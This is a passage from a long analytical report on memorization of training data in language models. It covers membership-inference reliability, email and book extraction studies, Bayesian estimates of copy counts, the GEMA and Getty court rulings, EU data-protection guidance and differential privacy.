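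Some of Nik Khah's own results point the other way. For the famous lines, the gap between original and edited versions grew with model size, from 0.55 nats per token at 1 billion parameters to 0.79 at 7 billion and 0.93 at 13 billion. Across famous and mid-book sentences together, the gap rose with the number of copies in the 13-billion-parameter model (rank correlation 0.206), but not in the smaller ones. Every model saw the same lines, so fame alone cannot explain why the gap rose with copies only in the largest. Larger models may retain more from each exposure, and an even larger one might show a clear effect at ordinary numbers of copies.

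The results do not entirely rule out fame as an explanation, because a larger model may also learn more from text that discusses or adapts a famous line. The correlation depends heavily on twelve sentences and an 8-bit model, and it was one of three correlations Nik Khah tested. The increase between 1 and 7 billion parameters is somewhat more reliable because it does not involve the 8-bit runs.

### How reliable membership tests are

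Membership inference turns these comparisons into a verdict on one text. The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, is among the strongest methods. The tester trains many reference models, some with the text and some without, and calculates

ratio = how typical the target model's loss is of models trained with the text ÷ how typical it is of models trained without it

A ratio well above 1 suggests that the target trained on the text.

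Hayes and colleagues tested this method under unusually good conditions, training more than 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and using 128 of them for each test. With one pass over the usual amount of data for each model's size, the AUC never reached 0.7. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%, so a shortage of reference models was not the main reason it was low. Repetition helped more, raising the AUC for a 140-million-parameter model from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes.

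When every model trained on the same 8.3 million documents, larger models were easier to test, but when the data grew in proportion to model size, the AUC fell from 0.699 at 85 million parameters to 0.553 at about 1 billion. A low score for a large model is therefore not evidence that it has little capacity to memorize. Verdicts on single documents were also unstable, and many depended on the random order of training.

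Auditors without reference models have to rely on the target model's own predictions. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 tests that do this on OLMo 2 models, using controls matched for vocabulary and, where possible, date and quality. The best tests averaged an AUC of 0.68. One of them compared the model's loss on a text with how much an ordinary compression program could shrink it. Deliberately mismatching the controls changed AUCs by as much as 0.42.

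Even 0.68 may overstate how well the test works, because the texts in the two groups could still differ in difficulty. Banaei and colleagues matched their pairs for difficulty, and the same compression test had an AUC of 0.517. The two studies used different texts and exposures, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

A respectable AUC can also go with very few correct accusations. Using the institute's model as a reference, Banaei and colleagues had an AUC of 0.767 for documents inserted once, but detected only 3.8% of them at a 1% false alarm rate. How far an auditor can trust a flag depends on p, the share of tested texts that the model really trained on:

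share of flags that are correct = 0.038p ÷ [0.038p + 0.01(1 − p)]

If half the texts were in the training data, 79% of the flags are correct, but fewer than 1% are correct if only 0.2% of the texts were in it. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) similarly reports that LiRA's precision falls well below its near-perfect published levels under realistic conditions, although its scores are still useful for ranking texts.

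Some single documents are easier to detect than others. Using a separate threshold for each kind of text, Banaei and colleagues detected 52% of StackExchange posts, which are short and often formulaic, but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers.

Testing a collection works much better than testing one document, because small effects add up. With 13 matched pairs, the team had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the inserted documents. They needed only 14 pairs when the reference was another model the institute had released, trained on the same data in a different order, but 87 when it was a checkpoint from before the final stage. The controls still had to match the documents being tested. When the team compared 13 arXiv papers that the model had never processed with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly indicated training on the papers more than 99.9% of the time.

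### Why a membership score is not proof

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that no membership test can give convincing evidence that a commercial model trained on a particular document. To accuse a developer fairly, the accuser has to show that the test result would be unlikely if the developer had left the document out. An outsider can't know how the model would have behaved without the document, because they have neither the rest of the training data nor the means to retrain the model.

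People who accuse a model of training on their text usually compare that text with articles published after the model's training cutoff, but a test can then separate the two sets by age. An author could instead use unpublished drafts, which are closer in style, but publishing a text also leads other people to write about it online. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the novels would still assign a higher probability to the version with "Harry Potter", because it would have learned the name from reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan sites. A fair comparison would require a world in which people had spent decades writing about Leo Osborne.

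The argument applies fully to closed models. For OLMo 2, Banaei and colleagues could produce something close to the missing comparison because the data and training order are public. Even then, near-duplicates can mislead the test. Liu and colleagues recommend that auditors who cannot exclude them report exposure to the family of near-duplicates and give no verdict on the exact document. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) instead limits the share of false identifications across a set of flagged texts, but each individual verdict remains uncertain.

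Zhang, Das and colleagues describe sounder kinds of evidence. An author can add a random string to a document before publishing it and later check how the model ranks that string among all the others that could have been drawn. If the model never trained on the string, and nobody else copied or responded to it,

chance that the string ranks in the top k ≤ k ÷ number of possible strings

With 1,000 possible strings, the chosen string would rank in the top ten by luck at most 1% of the time. The random draw provides the comparison that ordinary text lacks, without retraining. A watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern in the wording, works on a similar principle. Neither method helps with a document already published without a random string or watermark.

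The remaining option for such a document is to extract a long, distinctive passage using a prompt that does not reveal it. The passage must be long because short matches are common. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) found that even prompts absent from the training data shared runs of 6.5 to 8 tokens with it on average, and never more than 49. A longer match is strong evidence that the model processed the wording somewhere, but the source could be a quotation or reprint rather than the author's own page.

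## Working back from recall to exposure in an audit

In most experiments on language models, researchers know how often a model processed a text and measure how well the model recalls it. An auditor has to reason in the opposite direction, from a text the model has produced to the number of copies its training data probably contained. Even if a model recalls one in four heavily repeated texts, most of the texts it recalls may have appeared only once in the training data, because single-copy texts are far more common.

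### Recovery rates for email addresses

In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) measured the recovery rates that such an estimate needs. They used the Enron corpus, which contains about half a million emails from the energy company and is part of the Pile. They tested seven models trained on the Pile, with 70 million to 6 billion parameters, using three kinds of prompt and three random seeds, for a total of 63 runs of 5,000 outputs each. An address counted as recovered if it appeared in at least one output and in both the original emails and the Pile's version of them.

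The check against the data matters because models readily invent addresses. In one setting, GPT-Neo 1.3B generated an average of 1,632 different strings per run that looked like email addresses, but only 27 of them matched the Enron data.

| Copies in the training data | Addresses | Recovered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,806 | 3 | 0.17% |
| 2–3 | 23,173 | 76 | 0.33% |
| 4–5 | 15,864 | 49 | 0.31% |
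| 6–13 | 28,192 | 189 | 0.67% |
| 14–49 | 13,232 | 335 | 2.5% |
| 50 or more | 4,422 | 1,191 | 26.9% |

The rate stays below 1% up to 13 copies and then climbs steeply. The model produced addresses with 50 or more copies about 160 times as often as addresses with one.

Some of these recoveries may be good guesses. As Makhlouf and colleagues point out, a model that has learned the pattern first.last@enron.com can produce a real address from a name alone. Only three of the recovered addresses had a single copy, so three lucky guesses would account for all of them. Processing had removed some information from the Pile's version of the emails, so the team could have counted, as a control, how often the models produced addresses that survived only in the originals.

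### From recovery rates to a probable copy count

Bayes' rule converts recovery rates into the probability that a recalled text had many copies. In terms of odds,

odds of many copies after recall = odds before recall × (recovery rate with many copies ÷ recovery rate with one copy)

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 texts with 50 or more copies and a million texts with one copy, and a model recalls them at the rates in the table. It would recall about 269 of the heavily repeated texts and 1,661 of the single-copy texts, so only 14% of the recalled texts (269 of 1,930) would be heavily repeated. An auditor who attributed every case of recall to heavy repetition would be wrong about six times out of seven, even though repetition raises the recall rate 160-fold.

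The answer depends heavily on the assumed ratio of 1,000 to 1. Among the Enron addresses, those with 50 or more copies outnumber those with one. Of the 1,194 recovered addresses in these two groups, 1,191 (99.7%) had 50 or more copies. So with the same recovery rates, a recovered address probably had a single copy in the imaginary corpus but 50 or more in the Enron emails.

The 14% is also imprecise because it rests on three recoveries. A 95% confidence interval for the single-copy rate runs from about 0.03% to 0.49%, which would put the chance of heavy repetition anywhere between 5% and 44%. For phone numbers in the same emails, the models recovered 1.4% of those with one copy and 26.3% of those with 46 or more, a ratio of 19. Under the same 1,000-to-1 assumption, a recovered phone number has less than a 2% chance of having been heavily repeated. Office phone numbers often share their first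 digits, which may make them easier to guess.

In a real audit, the copy counts in between also matter. An Enron address picked at random has a 5% chance of having 50 or more copies. A recovered address has a 65% chance of having 50 or more, an 18% chance of having 14 to 49, a 10% chance of having 6 to 13, and a 7% chance of having fewer than 6.

Failure to recover an address is much weaker evidence about its exposure. In all 315,000 outputs, the models never produced 3,231 of the 4,422 most repeated addresses. By the same rule, a failure lowers the odds that an address was heavily repeated rather than present as a single copy by only about a quarter.

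These rates pool all 63 runs, so they describe the chance that at least one of seven models produced an address at least once. An auditor with one model needs the rates for that model. The per-run averages imply that a recovered address turned up in about three runs. The repeat appearances were probably mostly of heavily copied addresses, in which case the ratio within a single run would be higher than 160.

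### The answer changes with the model

Larger models recovered far more addresses. With a blank email header as the prompt, Pythia 160M produced about six real addresses per run and Pythia 1.4B about 263. A larger share of the address-like strings from larger models also matched the Enron data, 4.1% for Pythia 1.4B compared with 0.3% for Pythia 70M. But Makhlouf and colleagues did not break down recovery by both model size and copy count, so we cannot tell from their data how size changes the ratio.

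Suppose a hypothetical, much larger model recalls 5% of texts with one copy and 80% of texts with 50 or more. It recalls more of both kinds, but the ratio between the two rates has fallen from 160 to 16. In the corpus where single-copy texts outnumber heavily repeated ones 1,000 to 1, the chance that a recalled text was heavily repeated falls from 14% to 1.6%. Recall by a very capable model tends to be weaker evidence of repetition because the rate for heavily repeated texts cannot exceed 100%, while the rate for single-copy texts can still rise.

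The trend may not hold among very small models. A model that retains almost nothing will produce real addresses mainly by guessing, and guesses succeed about equally often for rare and common addresses. As model size increases from there, the ratio would probably rise before it falls.

The dose-response curves that Noor and colleagues measured for planted contact details show that an estimate of exposure depends heavily on which model's curve is used. Suppose that details with five copies outnumber those with 50 by ten to one, and that a model reveals one of them. The chance that the revealed detail had 50 copies is 38% for Llama-3.2-1B and 18% for Gemma-2-2B. For Gemma-3-1B it is close to 100%, because that model revealed none of the details with five copies.

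### Counting the copies behind generated text

An auditor who has an index of the whole corpus can search it for the model's outputs instead of using Bayes' rule. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* does this for 10,000 outputs per setting, finding the longest stretch of each output that occurs word for word in the training data. The next table covers matches of at least 50 tokens from two models, Comma (7 billion parameters, trained on openly licensed text) and the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.

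| Model and prompt | Outputs with a long match | First 50 tokens occur once | First 50 tokens occur 100 times or more | Whole match occurs once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, no prompt | 1,767 | 18% | 40% | 50% |
| Comma, start of a training document | 1,358 | 19% | 40% | 44% |
| OLMo 3, no prompt | 4,136 | 0% | 31% | 1% |
| OLMo 3, start of a training document | 901 | 1% | 46% | 5% |

When Comma generates text without a prompt, 18% of matches occur only once by one count and 50% by the other. The counts differ because a long passage can never occur more often than any part of it. Suppose 200 programs in a corpus open with the same licence, 30 of them continue with the same notice, and only one of those 30 then names a certain author. If a model generates all three parts, the whole passage occurs once in the corpus, but its first 50 tokens occur 200 times.

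The search method widens the gap because it extends a match for as long as at least one document agrees with the output, so often only one document still agrees by the end. The 50% is therefore poor evidence that Comma memorized half of these passages from a single copy. The count for the first 50 tokens is more useful, but those tokens may be a standard opening that comes before the distinctive part. An auditor can avoid both problems by reporting counts for several 50-token windows along the match.

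Even a window that occurs once in the corpus may have had several exposures during training. Comma trained on 2 trillion tokens drawn from a corpus of about 464 billion, an average of 4.3 passes. Copy counts also reflect how the corpus was built. Almost nothing OLMo 3 generated occurs only once in its corpus, because the corpus often contains near-duplicate documents side by side.

These counts estimate how many copies a recalled text had, but they don't establish that the copies caused the recall. Much of what the models generated without a prompt was licences, code and templates, which are both heavily repeated and easy to predict.

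### Four levels of access

How far an auditor can separate the causes depends on what the developer makes available.

| Access | Possible comparisons | What stays unidentified | What the auditor may write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The same model without the text, with one copy and with many; several model sizes | Whether results from small test models hold at full size | "With one copy instead of 50, the extraction rate fell from x to y." |
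| Corpus and weights | Recall of texts with similar copy counts; matched texts absent from the corpus; other models in the family | Whether this model would have recalled this text from fewer copies | "The text occurs c times, and the model recalls r% of similar texts with that count." |
| Weights only | Exact probabilities for the text and for control texts; other models | Number of copies, effect of capacity, and which source supplied the wording | "The model memorized this passage, judged against these controls." |
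| Queries only | Outputs from different prompts and repeated attempts | All of the above, and sometimes whether the words came from the model's parameters | "The service returned this passage in k of n attempts on this date." |

Retraining lets the auditor vary the number of copies and measure the effect on recall. For a large model, this will usually mean repeating a fine-tuning stage, since full pretraining costs too much. Each condition needs more than one run. In several of the models that Noor and colleagues trained, the lowest copy count at which the model reproduced any planted detail changed with the random seed. An auditor who compares single runs could mistake that variation for an effect of repetition.

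An auditor with the corpus and the weights can count copies but can't remove them. The count should cover the whole corpus, including near-duplicates, because the disputed document may not be the source. When *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* prompted models with the first 50 tokens of training documents, only 1.0% to 2.2% of outputs reproduced the true next 50 tokens, while 9% to 14% contained a long match from somewhere in the corpus, so most of the long matches came from other documents. If the model fails on reworded questions, that adds some support for repetition as the explanation for the recall, as the page-retrieval experiment suggested.

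With the weights alone, the auditor can still calculate the exact probability of a passage and compare it with the probabilities of matched texts that the model never processed. Cooper and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on extractable memorization, turn the comparison into a p-value:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the passage) ÷ (number of controls + 1)

With 99 controls, p cannot fall below 1%, so an auditor who wants a false-alarm rate of 0.1% needs at least 999 controls. The rate applies to each passage separately, so an auditor who tests 1,000 unseen passages at the 1% level should expect about ten false claims of memorization.

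The auditor has to score the passage and the controls with the same prompting method, especially if that method involves searching for prompts that work. One published method counts a sentence as memorized if a search finds a shorter prompt that makes the model produce it. Using a slightly relaxed version on Llama 2 13B, Cooper and colleagues found qualifying prompts for both a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training cutoff.

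### Books in open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, but usually not its training data. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 such models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated ebooks. Several of the models, including the Llama and Pythia families, had trained on Books3, but the developers of three others had not disclosed whether they used it.

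The team moved a 100-token window through each book about ten characters at a time, gave the model the first 50 tokens, and calculated the probability of the next 50. A passage counted as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extracted passage.

Llama 3.1 70B could produce only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, but it could produce essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*. For most of the 200 books, its coverage was below 2%. An average extraction rate is therefore a poor guide to any particular book.

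The contrast between *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *Sandman Slim* also depends on the model. The table gives coverage at a stricter threshold of 1%.

| Model | *Harry Potter* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

All three models were trained on Books3. The two Llama models are almost the same size, so size cannot explain why the newer one recalls so much more of *Harry Potter*. Meta may have made more passes over the books, collected more copies from other sources or changed its training settings, but an auditor cannot tell which from the weights.

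The models with undisclosed data, DeepSeek V1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, also gave high probabilities to distinctive passages from some of the books. The team concluded that these models had trained on at least parts of those books. Coverage varied widely. For Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, it was about 49% for Llama 3.1 70B, 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B. An auditor cannot tell whether the lower figures come from fewer copies in the training data, from quotations alone or from training that retained less.

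A model may recall text from a book because the book quotes something the model saw elsewhere. Microsoft's Phi 4, used as a control, did not train on whole copyrighted books, yet it could produce text from four places in Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. All four were famous quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama.

The threshold of 0.1% was deliberately cautious. The 2026 paper by Cooper and colleagues calibrates it by pairing each of four Books3 titles with a book that the same author published after Llama 3.1's training cutoff. The highest probability of any 50-token passage in the newer book becomes the threshold for the older one. The researchers first had to remove quotations from the newer books. The latest *Hunger Games* novel, for instance, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven".

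For Llama 3.1 70B, the resulting thresholds lay between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By this standard, the model had memorized more than two-thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* (68.5%), just over half of *The Hunger Games* (53.3%) and a little under a third of Coates's book (31.3%). In *Killer Instinct*, only one 50-token window passed the threshold. Each threshold comes from a single control book, so the method has no known false-alarm rate. But with thresholds 100,000 times higher, 55.6%, 46.4% and 28.4% of the first three books still counted as memorized, so the results don't depend much on the exact cutoff.

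Much of this memorized text would never appear in practice. To have a 95% chance of generating a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, a user would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. In 100,000 attempts, a user could expect to extract only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* verbatim. An auditor with the weights should therefore report how much the model memorized separately from how much a user could realistically extract.

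*Killer Instinct* was also in the training data, so a model's failure to recall a book does not show that the developer left it out. Lemley and Cooper make the same point about *Sandman Slim*. When they prompted Llama 3.1 70B with the novel's first few sentences, the model invented a continuation that named the novel's hero, James Stark, whom the prompt had not mentioned. The model had learned something about the book, from the novel or from people writing about it, without retaining the wording.

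### Popularity and web counts as substitutes

Without the corpus, an auditor can estimate copies from a book's popularity or from the number of web pages that contain a passage, but the evidence for using popularity is limited. The 2025 book study by Cooper and colleagues provides some evidence. The team included popular titles because they suspected that duplicates elsewhere would make them easier to memorize, and the books that models recalled most were often popular ones. But they did not count copies, and *Hubble* found that popularity made little difference when books had the same number of copies. Popularity is also of little use for distinguishing between one author's books, and Cooper's team found that recall varied even among books by Coates.

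Duplication of a specific passage is a better clue. The seven largest models all recalled the same two places in Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which contain famous quotations that the team found in many copies online. Most of these models recalled little of the rest of the novel. Because all the passages come from the same book, differences in author, genre and publication date cannot explain why the models recalled some better than others. However, the quoted lines may also be unusually distinctive, which could explain both why people quote them and why models retain them.

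A web count is still a weak substitute for a copy count. It describes the web on the day of the search, but the developer may have collected the training data years earlier and then filtered and deduplicated it. It misses sources that are not ordinary web pages, such as Books3. A passage with no search results could therefore have dozens of copies in the corpus, more than a passage with 10,000 results. A web count also doesn't include the number of training passes over the data.

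In the Bayes calculation, the number of web pages containing a passage affects the starting odds that it was heavily repeated, before recall is considered. If the passage appears on thousands of pages, starting at 1,000 to 1 against heavy repetition sets the odds too low. But nobody has measured how well web counts predict the number of copies in a commercial corpus, so the auditor should show the result for several starting odds.

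### Commercial products

A customer of a commercial service usually has less control than someone who has downloaded the weights, and the service contains more than the model. Lemley and Cooper explain that filters can prevent a product from returning text that its model has memorized. Some services also retrieve documents and add them to the prompt, so a word-for-word passage may come from a database instead of the model's weights. Makhlouf and colleagues tested an attack on such systems that treats a close match as a sign that the document is in the database.

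According to Lemley and Cooper, researchers have obtained near-verbatim passages of books from commercial models. Even if an auditor can rule out retrieval, they can't tell from such a passage how many copies of it were in the training data. The auditor often doesn't know the model's size either, so they can't separate the effects of repetition and capacity.

Auditors who lack the training data can compare a model's outputs with a large sample of the web. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* describes an earlier study that did this with a 10-terabyte snapshot. Under ordinary prompts, up to 15% of the text that chat models wrote belonged to strings of at least 50 characters that also occurred in the snapshot. Because the snapshot misses some sources in the real corpus, this figure understates overlap with the training data. It may still overstate memorization, because 50 characters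 is only about a dozen tokens, and models often write strings of that length that match text they never processed.

If a passage fails to appear in n independent attempts, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that its probability per attempt is below about 3/n. After a thousand failures, that limit is about 0.3% for the service, prompt and date tested. The model's own probability of producing the passage could be much higher if a filter removed it before the auditor saw the output.

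## What data governance asks of this evidence

Courts and regulators want to know whether a developer used a text, whether the trained model stores it, whether someone can extract it, and whether the developer took reasonable care. They rarely need to know why the model recalls it. An auditor can often answer questions about use, storage and extraction without separating capacity from exposure, but judging care or choosing a remedy usually requires separating them.

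### Whether the developer used the text

Training on a text once counts as using it, so it makes no legal difference whether repetition or model size explains why a model recalls the text. The distinction does affect what an auditor can detect. In *Hubble*'s larger-corpus model, texts that appeared once in the training data were almost indistinguishable from unseen ones, so a developer's own records are better evidence of use than the model's behaviour.

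Neither of the two best-known European cases tested whether works were used in training by examining the model's behaviour. In GEMA v OpenAI, a German music collecting society sued over nine song lyrics. The Munich judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), treats it as undisputed that the lyrics were in OpenAI's training data. In Getty Images v Stability AI, a photo agency sued the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion in London. Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its (secondary) copyright infringement claims* explains that Getty dropped its claims about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the UK.

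The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for these summaries, issued in July 2025, covers the main datasets, the most heavily scraped web domains and the size of the data in broad ranges. A summary may show that a developer scraped a newspaper's site, but not whether a particular article survived filtering, how many copies of it were in the training data or how many passes the developer made over that data. The template also does not require memorization tests.

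### Whether the model stores it

In November 2025 the Munich court held that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained copies of the lyrics. GEMA's lawyers had asked the chatbot for each song by title, without a web search, and received recognizable versions with some changes. OpenAI objected that users can provoke outputs, and presented a riddle of 13 small tasks whose combined answers made up lines from two of the songs. The judges thought the riddle supported GEMA because it was so different from GEMA's simple questions.

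The judges ruled out chance because the lyrics are long and complex. That reasoning is sound for whole verses, since structure alone rarely produces a long match. The court's method for detecting memorization without the training data is weaker. It relies on the model's high certainty about memorized content, but a model can be just as certain about a counting pattern or a standard licence, so the method needs control texts.

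LG München I cited a study of code models when it noted that memorization occurs mainly in large models and that researchers suspect repetition as a cause. The court did not try to separate model size from repetition, because its decision did not depend on how memorization happens. It reasoned that a model contains the lyrics if they can be reproduced from it, much as an MP3 file contains a song although it discards part of the sound.

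The ruling is not final, and HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. In 2026 the regional court took the same view of a music generator in GEMA v Suno, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026).

The English High Court reached the opposite result in Getty, also in November 2025. *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (Sookman, 2025) quotes the judge's finding that the weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy". Getty had argued that the model became an infringing copy as soon as Stability made it, because training had involved copying. Getty's argument was based on how the model was made, whereas GEMA could point to particular works that a model had reproduced.

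The finding about Getty's photographs does not settle the matter for every training image. Lemley and Cooper cite research that extracted some training images from Stable Diffusion. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal (Mondaq, *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*), and the Court of Appeal is due to hear the case in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*).

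According to Lemley and Cooper, the US Copyright Office took the position in its 2025 report on AI training that model weights are fixed in a tangible medium, so anything they contain is a fixed copy too. They point out that the office cited no case for this. The position also leaves open what the weights contain, which memorization tests are meant to determine.

A 2026 paper co-written by Lemley, who has represented AI developers in some of the cases it discusses, predicts that US courts will find that a model contains a copy of a work only where the work is straightforward to extract, though it calls that unsatisfying as policy. No US court had decided the question when the paper was written. The answer matters because if a model contains a copy of a novel, everyone who downloads the weights makes another copy, even if nobody ever prompts for the novel.

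### Whether anyone can get it out

A model's weights can contain a passage that almost never appears in its output, as with much of *The Da Vinci Code* in Llama 3.1 70B. Such a passage might not count as a copy under the approach that Lemley and Cooper predict. The Munich court would probably count it, because it held that a copy exists even if perceiving it takes special knowledge, such as full access to the parameters.

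Liability for outputs can arise whether or not the model itself is a copy. An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable for Gemini responses that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

The most detailed test for personal data comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting the data directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, even by accident, are both insignificant. Authorities have to consider all the means people are reasonably likely to use, taking into account cost and time. An attack that needs 10²¹ attempts would hardly count as reasonably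 likely. The opinion also allows for different levels of testing, since an internal model faces fewer attackers than one anybody can download.

The board reasoned that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. It relied on published research, including the extraction attacks by Nasr and colleagues and the argument by Zhang, Das and colleagues that membership tests cannot prove a model was trained on particular data. It also warned that a model's resistance to known attacks is evidence only about those attacks.

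The likelihood of extracting personal data must be insignificant for every person in the data, so a low average extraction rate is not enough. Llama 3.1 70B recalled little of most books but nearly all of *1984*, and a model could likewise recall the details of a person whose information had spread widely, even if it recalled little about most people. Separating capacity from exposure helps an authority decide whom to test. If the model recalls only heavily repeated details, tests can concentrate on people who appear often. If it also recalls rare details, the authority needs to test a sample of people who appear once.

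One document on the EDPB's list bears directly on capacity. Authorities should ideally check whether the developer has documented the ratio of training data to parameters and analysed its effect on the model. The ratio gives a rough ceiling on how much of the corpus the model could hold, but it cannot show that one person's phone number is absent, since the earlier estimate for an 8-billion-parameter model left room for tens of thousands of books. The ratio also omits the number of passes over the data, so two models with the same ratio may have had very different exposure to each text.

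The board considers that if a developer unlawfully trained a model on personal data but then made the model anonymous, EU data protection law would not apply to the model's later operation, as long as that operation involves no personal data. This gives developers a strong reason to claim anonymity, so authorities have good reason to ask for more evidence than an average result.

### Whether the developer took reasonable care

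Suppose two models reproduce the same private letter. One developer left 64 copies of it in the training data, while the other removed all but one. The harm to the letter's author is the same, but only the first developer failed to remove duplicates. The second may still have been careless if that developer knew that a model of that size memorizes rare texts.

If the model's training data included texts planted at random copy counts, an auditor can estimate how much the extra copies mattered. Among recalled texts with c copies,

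share that needed the extra copies ≥ 1 − (recall rate with one copy ÷ recall rate with c copies)

In the fine-tuning experiment by Noor and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B revealed 0.8% of planted details with one copy and 88.1% of those with ten. If the two groups of details were equally easy to learn, at least 99% of the ten-copy details it revealed would have stayed hidden with one copy. Epidemiologists use a similar calculation to estimate how often an exposure caused a disease. If a much larger model recalled 40% of texts with one copy and 80% of those with 64, the minimum share that depended on the extra copies would fall to 50%, and poor data cleaning would explain much less of the risk.

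The result is an average over the planted texts, so it applies to the letter only if the letter resembles those texts. The auditor also has to count near-duplicates, because a letter with one exact copy and 63 edited copies does not belong in the one-copy group.

The EDPB advises authorities to check whether the developer chose suitable sources and filtered out irrelevant personal data, which limits exposure. They should also check whether the developer used training methods that reduce overfitting or protect privacy, which limit what a model retains from the data it processes.

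The Munich court made the provider responsible for preventing further infringement, although training data is hard to remove from a finished model. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that compliance may require output filters, licences and retraining for later versions. A filter changes neither the model's exposure to the lyrics nor its capacity to memorize them. It can stop a product from displaying the lyrics, but anyone with direct access to the weights can still extract them.

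### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can change the result of training. Take two datasets that differ in a single example. A training method is differentially private if, for every set of possible resulting models,

P(result in the set, with the example) ≤ e^ε × P(result in the set, without it) + δ

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. The term δ is a small allowance for cases where the main bound fails. At ε = 5, one example can make a set of outcomes up to about 148 times as likely, plus δ.

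To achieve this, the developer changes how training updates the parameters. The algorithm limits the size of the change each example can make, then combines the changes and adds random noise. If the noise is large enough, an observer cannot tell with confidence whether a particular example contributed.

The calculation of ε covers every pass over the data but normally treats each copy of a text as a separate example. For a text with k copies, the factor in the basic guarantee grows from e^ε to e^(kε), and the allowance δ grows too. With 50 copies and ε = 5, the factor is e²⁵⁰, a number with 109 digits, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out. Near-duplicates weaken it similarly. Differential privacy therefore best suits the rare texts that deduplication cannot help, and deduplication makes its guarantee more meaningful.

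In practice, the protection can extend well beyond the guarantee. In the fine-tuning experiment by Noor and colleagues, noise corresponding to ε = 5 stopped all extraction, even for details with 50 copies. Ten sampled attempts to extract each value also failed. In a separate audit, they found no extraction at 1, 10 or 50 copies with ε set to 3, 5 or 8.

Of the 9,600 greedy attempts in the main experiment, only 960 involved values with 50 copies. If those attempts had been independent, the result would be compatible with a true extraction rate of up to about 0.3%, but they were not fully independent because the same 80 values recurred across models and training runs. The attacker had only the text before each value, and the team notes that stronger prompts or more samples might reveal something.

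The protection was expensive. The table shows accuracy on a language-inference test with three possible answers.

| Model | Clipping only | Clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 80.7% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 86.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 78.3% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 63.9% | 32.4% |

VaultGemma's results were at chance level. Some of the protection may come from these models learning less of everything. Tuning private and ordinary models to the same accuracy before measuring extraction would give a more useful comparison.

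Private training also protects only the data used in that stage of training. VaultGemma was pretrained privately, but after ordinary fine-tuning it revealed almost half of the planted details that appeared 50 times. A developer's claim that its model was privately pretrained therefore does not cover customer records added later.

### What each remedy leaves

| Remedy | What it acts on | What it leaves |
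|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | Number of copies | Missed near-duplicates, repeated passes, texts retained from one copy |
| Larger corpus | A text's share of training, and overwriting by later text | All the copies |
| Sensitive data early | Time for later training to overwrite it | Later copies, earlier checkpoints |
| Smaller model | Capacity, and learning from each exposure | Heavily repeated texts |
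| Differential privacy | Influence of each example | Weak guarantee for repeated texts, lower accuracy, other training stages |

Deduplication is the best first step against repetition because it removes the cause with little loss of performance. But partial deduplication, such as cutting 50 copies to 20, may have almost no effect.

A larger corpus reduced recall in *Hubble* because the researchers added other text while keeping the number of planted copies fixed. Developers can't count on the same effect, because a developer that scrapes five times as much of the web will probably also collect more copies of a popular song, and the song's share of the corpus may not fall. Developers also tend to train larger models when they have more data, which increases recall.

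Placing sensitive data early in training has mixed support. It worked in *Hubble*, but in the OLMo 2 run that Banaei and colleagues replayed, the higher learning rate early on offset the forgetting. A developer would have to test the method with its own training schedule. It would also have to know which texts are sensitive, and it could usually leave those out instead.

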